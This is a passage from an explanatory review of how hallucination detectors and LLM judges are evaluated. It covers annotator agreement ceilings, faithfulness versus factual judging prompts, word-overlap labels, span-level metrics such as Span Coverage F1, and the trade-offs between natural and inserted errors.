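*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, lists three possible causes of low agreement between annotators. An annotator may overlook something, enter the wrong label by mistake, or really disagree with the others. To separate these causes, an adjudicator reviewed the possible errors that annotators or a model had found, along with their comments. A majority vote cannot separate them, because if two of three annotators overlook an error, the answer is recorded as clean.

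### What 60% agreement means for a judge

If two FAVABench annotators chose the same type 60.3% of the time, a judge as good as one of them would match the other's labels about 60% of the time. A score of 60% would therefore equal human performance, and wouldn't mean that the judge is wrong in 40% of cases.

Even a perfect judge would fall short of 100%. Suppose that every error has one correct type, that each annotator finds it with the same probability *a*, and that annotators make independent mistakes that never match. They then agree only when both are right:

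$$a^2 = 0.603 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.78$$

A judge that was always right would match one annotator's labels only 78% of the time. Adding annotators raises this limit. Under the same assumptions, that judge would match the majority label of three annotators 87% of the time, because at least two of them would be right that often.

These percentages cannot be converted directly into the F1 scores that Mishra and colleagues report. Real annotators probably do share some mistakes. If two people both tend to call imaginary events "unverifiable", they will agree more often without being right more often. The calculation also assumes that only one type is correct, which may not be true where the definitions overlap.

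AuthenHallu allows a more direct comparison because Ren and colleagues also calculated F1 between pairs of annotators. The annotators averaged 73.8 out of 100 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, while the best model scored 63.9 against the final labels. The model was therefore about ten points below human performance, although it was 36 points below a perfect score. The comparison is approximate because the human figure covers only the first half of the dataset and compares annotators with each other instead of with the final labels.

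### Correct answers labelled as hallucinations

Annotators can also agree closely on labels that measure the wrong thing. Valjakka and colleagues studied this problem in their October 2026 comparison of faithfulness and factual correctness. Three small open models each answered the same 300 questions, drawn in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (quiz questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions).

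One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up details that the short reference answer did not settle. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 90.3% of those 300, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. Kappa was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690.

Seven judges then labelled the 900 answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and it ruled out the use of outside knowledge. Under the factual prompt, a claim did not contradict the reference just by being absent from it, and correct additions were not hallucinations. If the reference answer to a question about the capital of France is "Paris", the reply "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination under both prompts, while "Paris, on the Seine" is one only under the faithfulness prompt.

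The table adds up the published counts for the three answering models. The human annotator had labelled 499 answers clean and 401 hallucinated.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: false alarms | Missed | Balanced accuracy | Factual prompt: false alarms | Missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 0.61 | 76 | 47 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 255 | 15 | 0.73 | 58 | 66 | 0.86 |
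| GPT-5 nano | 172 | 50 | 0.77 | 65 | 90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 0.86 | 54 | 58 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 181 | 61 | 0.74 | 51 | 136 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 278 | 48 | 0.66 | 95 | 122 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 108 | 0.65 | 26 | 260 | 0.65 |

GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 76% of the clean answers with the faithfulness prompt and 15% with the factual prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less. With the factual prompt, Llama 3 8B raised fewer false alarms but missed more hallucinations, although it had applied the factual rule correctly in six simple test cases.

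The factual prompt was also longer and broke the decision into a series of questions. To check whether this explained the improvement, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one. Changing the criterion made a detectable difference, but changing the structure did not. An even more detailed factual prompt brought no consistent gain.

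In another test, a judge's false-alarm rate with the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2% when the extra details were removed from the answers. These details, though true, therefore caused more than half of the false alarms, but not all.

The false alarms do not show that GPT-5.4 was a poor judge, because it was told to flag unsupported claims, and these include true additions. Claude Opus 4.7 may have scored better partly by following the same instructions less literally. The researchers did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so their results cannot show which judge applied that criterion more accurately. Faithfulness may be the right criterion for a summary of a supplied document.

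Another difference between the two prompts is that only the faithfulness prompt forbids outside knowledge. A judge that uses its own knowledge can recognise when an added claim is true, so part of the improvement may come from allowing outside knowledge.

With the factual prompt, the best judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, came close to human agreement on the answers of two of the three models. Their kappas were about 0.76 to 0.78, compared with 0.808 between the two people. On Mistral 7B's answers, their kappas were lower, at 0.62 and 0.71. The study covers only short English questions and small answering models, so these figures may not hold for longer answers.

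### Labels from word overlap

Many researchers avoid the cost of human labels by comparing each answer with the reference automatically. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, and usually calculates an F1 score from the length of that series. If the score falls below a threshold, researchers label the answer a hallucination.

Suppose the reference is "1889" and a model answers "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in Paris in 1889." The texts share one word, so precision is 1/11, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L is 0.17. Valjakka and colleagues cite four earlier studies that used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5, either of which would label this correct answer a hallucination. They found that the best thresholds on their own data were between 0.03 and 0.07.

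Lower thresholds did not solve the problem, because a wrong answer can easily share a few words with the reference. When the researchers chose the threshold on part of the data and tested it on the rest, ROUGE-L missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations and raised 63 false alarms.

An entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports another, missed only six hallucinations at its normal threshold but flagged 468 of the 499 clean answers. A detector tested against such labels would score well mostly by recognising answers that add something to the reference.

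### A score belongs to a detector and a test set

Belikova and Rykov express the wider problem in *Mycelium* as a formula for the score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B*:

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B\big(\Pi(d(x,y,E)),\, \ell\big)\right]$$

The detector receives an input *x*, a model's output *y* and evidence *E*. Π converts the detector's result into the form the benchmark uses, and μ compares this with the reference label ℓ. The score is the average over the benchmark's items, *D*, so it depends on the evidence, the conversion, the comparison, the labels and the items as well as on the detector.

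The source of the errors determines *D*. Belikova and Rykov distinguish natural errors, inserted errors and an intermediate group they call semi-natural. For PsiloQA, for example, researchers asked models questions without giving them the text needed to answer. They didn't tell the models to make errors, but withholding the text made errors much more likely.

Benchmarks can be hard to classify by the source of their errors. Belikova and Rykov list FAVABench among the benchmarks with inserted errors, but Mishra and colleagues inserted errors only into FAVA's training data. The errors in FAVABench come from ordinary answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2.

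The available labels determine what ℓ can record. Belikova and Rykov match similar labels from different schemes but stress that they are not equivalent. For instance, RAGTruth's "baseless information" corresponds to both "invented" and "unverifiable" in FAVA. A detector's FAVA labels can be converted into RAGTruth's, but a "baseless information" label is not enough to choose between the two FAVA labels.

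The choice of unit affects both Π and μ. In one illustration, Belikova and Rykov score the same marks against references that consist of characters, words, names or whole sentences, and the score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00. Methods that check separate claims have a similar difficulty, because someone must first decide what counts as one claim. "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower in 1887" could count as one false claim, or as a true claim about the company and a false one about the date.

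### Span Coverage F1

Belikova and Rykov also examined how to score a judge that marks a shorter span than the annotator. Suppose the answer is "The tower opened in 1887", and the annotator marks "opened in 1887" but the judge marks only "1887". The judge has found the error, but exact matching gives it 0. Character F1 gives 2 × 4 / (4 + 14) = 0.44, because the judge marked 4 of the annotator's 14 characters.

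Their alternative, Span Coverage F1, asks whether each marked span lies completely inside a reference span. With *P* as the set of the judge's spans and *G* as the set of reference spans, the formulas are:

$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{number of spans in } P \text{ that lie inside a span in } G}{|P|}$$

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{number of spans in } G \text{ that contain a span in } P}{|G|}$$

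$$\text{Span Coverage F1} = \frac{2\,P_{\text{cov}}\,R_{\text{cov}}}{P_{\text{cov}} + R_{\text{cov}}}$$

In the example, the judge's "1887" lies inside the annotator's "opened in 1887", so both values are 1 and the judge gets full credit. If the two spans were swapped, both values and the score would be 0. Character F1 is 0.44 in either case.

Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator's marks on the 154 examples mentioned earlier against two references. The narrow reference contained the characters that a majority of the other annotators had marked, and the wide one contained those that at least one of them had marked.

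| Measure | Narrow reference | Wide reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.750 when the same marks were scored against a wider reference. Suppose one person marks "in 1887", and of the other three, two mark "1887" and one marks "opened in 1887". The first person's mark scores 0 against the narrow reference, "1887", which does not contain it, and 1 against the wide reference, "opened in 1887", which does.

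The increase follows from how Span Coverage F1 is defined, so it does not show that Span Coverage F1 is a better measure. The measure is useful if annotators tend to mark more than the faulty words, as they sometimes do. In 22.3% of the pairs of annotations that differed, one person's spans were nested inside the other's.

The new measure's weakness is that a judge that marked only the "1" in "1887" would also score 1.000. In Belikova and Rykov's one-character test, mentioned earlier, character F1 was only 0.057. They recommend reporting the new measure alongside one based on overlap. Otherwise, a developer could raise a detector's score just by shortening its marks.

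### The case for natural errors

Ren and colleagues argue that tests should use conversations between real users and chatbots. If researchers tell a model to write a plausible falsehood, the result may differ from the mistakes it makes when answering users.

Translation researchers have had the same debate. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), naturally occurring labelled errors were scarce, so one group, writing in 2021, corrupted good sentences and had a model reconstruct them as fluent text with a different meaning. In 2023, other researchers argued that these artificial errors were fundamentally different from real translation hallucinations, some of which repeat themselves or have no connection to the source sentence.

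*Lost in Speech* (2026) directly tests whether detectors learn to recognise machine-written style instead of false content. This is a risk with the inserted-error data, where the true articles were human-written and the false ones machine-written. The researchers had a model rewrite true articles without changing any facts, then ran two detectors on the originals and the rewrites.

The detector ReMBERT flagged 35.2% of the original true articles and 100% of the machine-rewritten ones, so it could not distinguish true from false in machine-written text. mDeBERTa flagged 58.6% of the rewritten true articles and 89.3% of the false ones, so it responded to content as well as style.

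Both detectors nevertheless did well on real-world articles in Russian and Kazakh. ReMBERT's macro F1 was higher on these articles than on inserted errors, at 0.819 against 0.786 in Russian and 0.883 against 0.863 in Kazakh. But people had written both the true and the false articles, so style could not mislead the detectors in the same way. A chatbot's answers are all machine-written, whether true or false, so ReMBERT would probably flag nearly all of them.

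### The case for inserted errors

The main argument for inserting errors is that some types of hallucination are too rare to collect naturally, as the irrelevant answers in K-FinHallu showed. Researchers need about 100 examples of a type to measure a judge's recall to within about ten percentage points, but AuthenHallu has only nine context-conflicting hallucinations.

A detector trained on inserted errors can also catch natural ones. The one Lin and colleagues trained caught all 20 hallucinations in their sample of real peer reviews. But a detector that catches only 86% of such errors would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. Twenty errors across nine types would average only about two per type, far too few to compare how well the detector catches each type.

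Inserted errors are also easier to label, because someone who can see the original text and the change does not have to search for the error or work out how many there are. This may help explain the fairly high agreement on the types in *Halluverse-M3*, where kappa was at least 0.74 in every language.

Natural errors are harder to label than inserted ones. *OptArgus* (2026) tests a system that checks mathematical models written by AI for optimisation problems, such as planning a delivery route. The tests used both single inserted errors and natural ones. Natural outputs could contain several errors that affected one another, and experts had difficulty applying the finer labels consistently, so the paper scores these outputs only on whether there was an error and on its broad category. The finer labels may therefore be available only for inserted errors, which are less realistic.

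Researchers can use inserted errors to get enough examples to compare types, and natural outputs to measure how often each type occurs and how many false alarms a judge raises. The mix of types affects a judge's overall recall. Suppose a judge catches 80% of inserted entity errors and 40% of inserted relation errors. On a test with equal numbers of each, its recall is 60%. If natural answers contain ten entity errors for every relation error, its expected recall is (10 × 80 + 40) / 11, or about 76%.

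That estimate assumes that the judge catches natural and inserted errors of the same type equally often. Researchers can test this for entity errors with a small natural sample, because those errors are common. Relation errors are rarer, so researchers would have to collect many more answers or rely on inserted errors.
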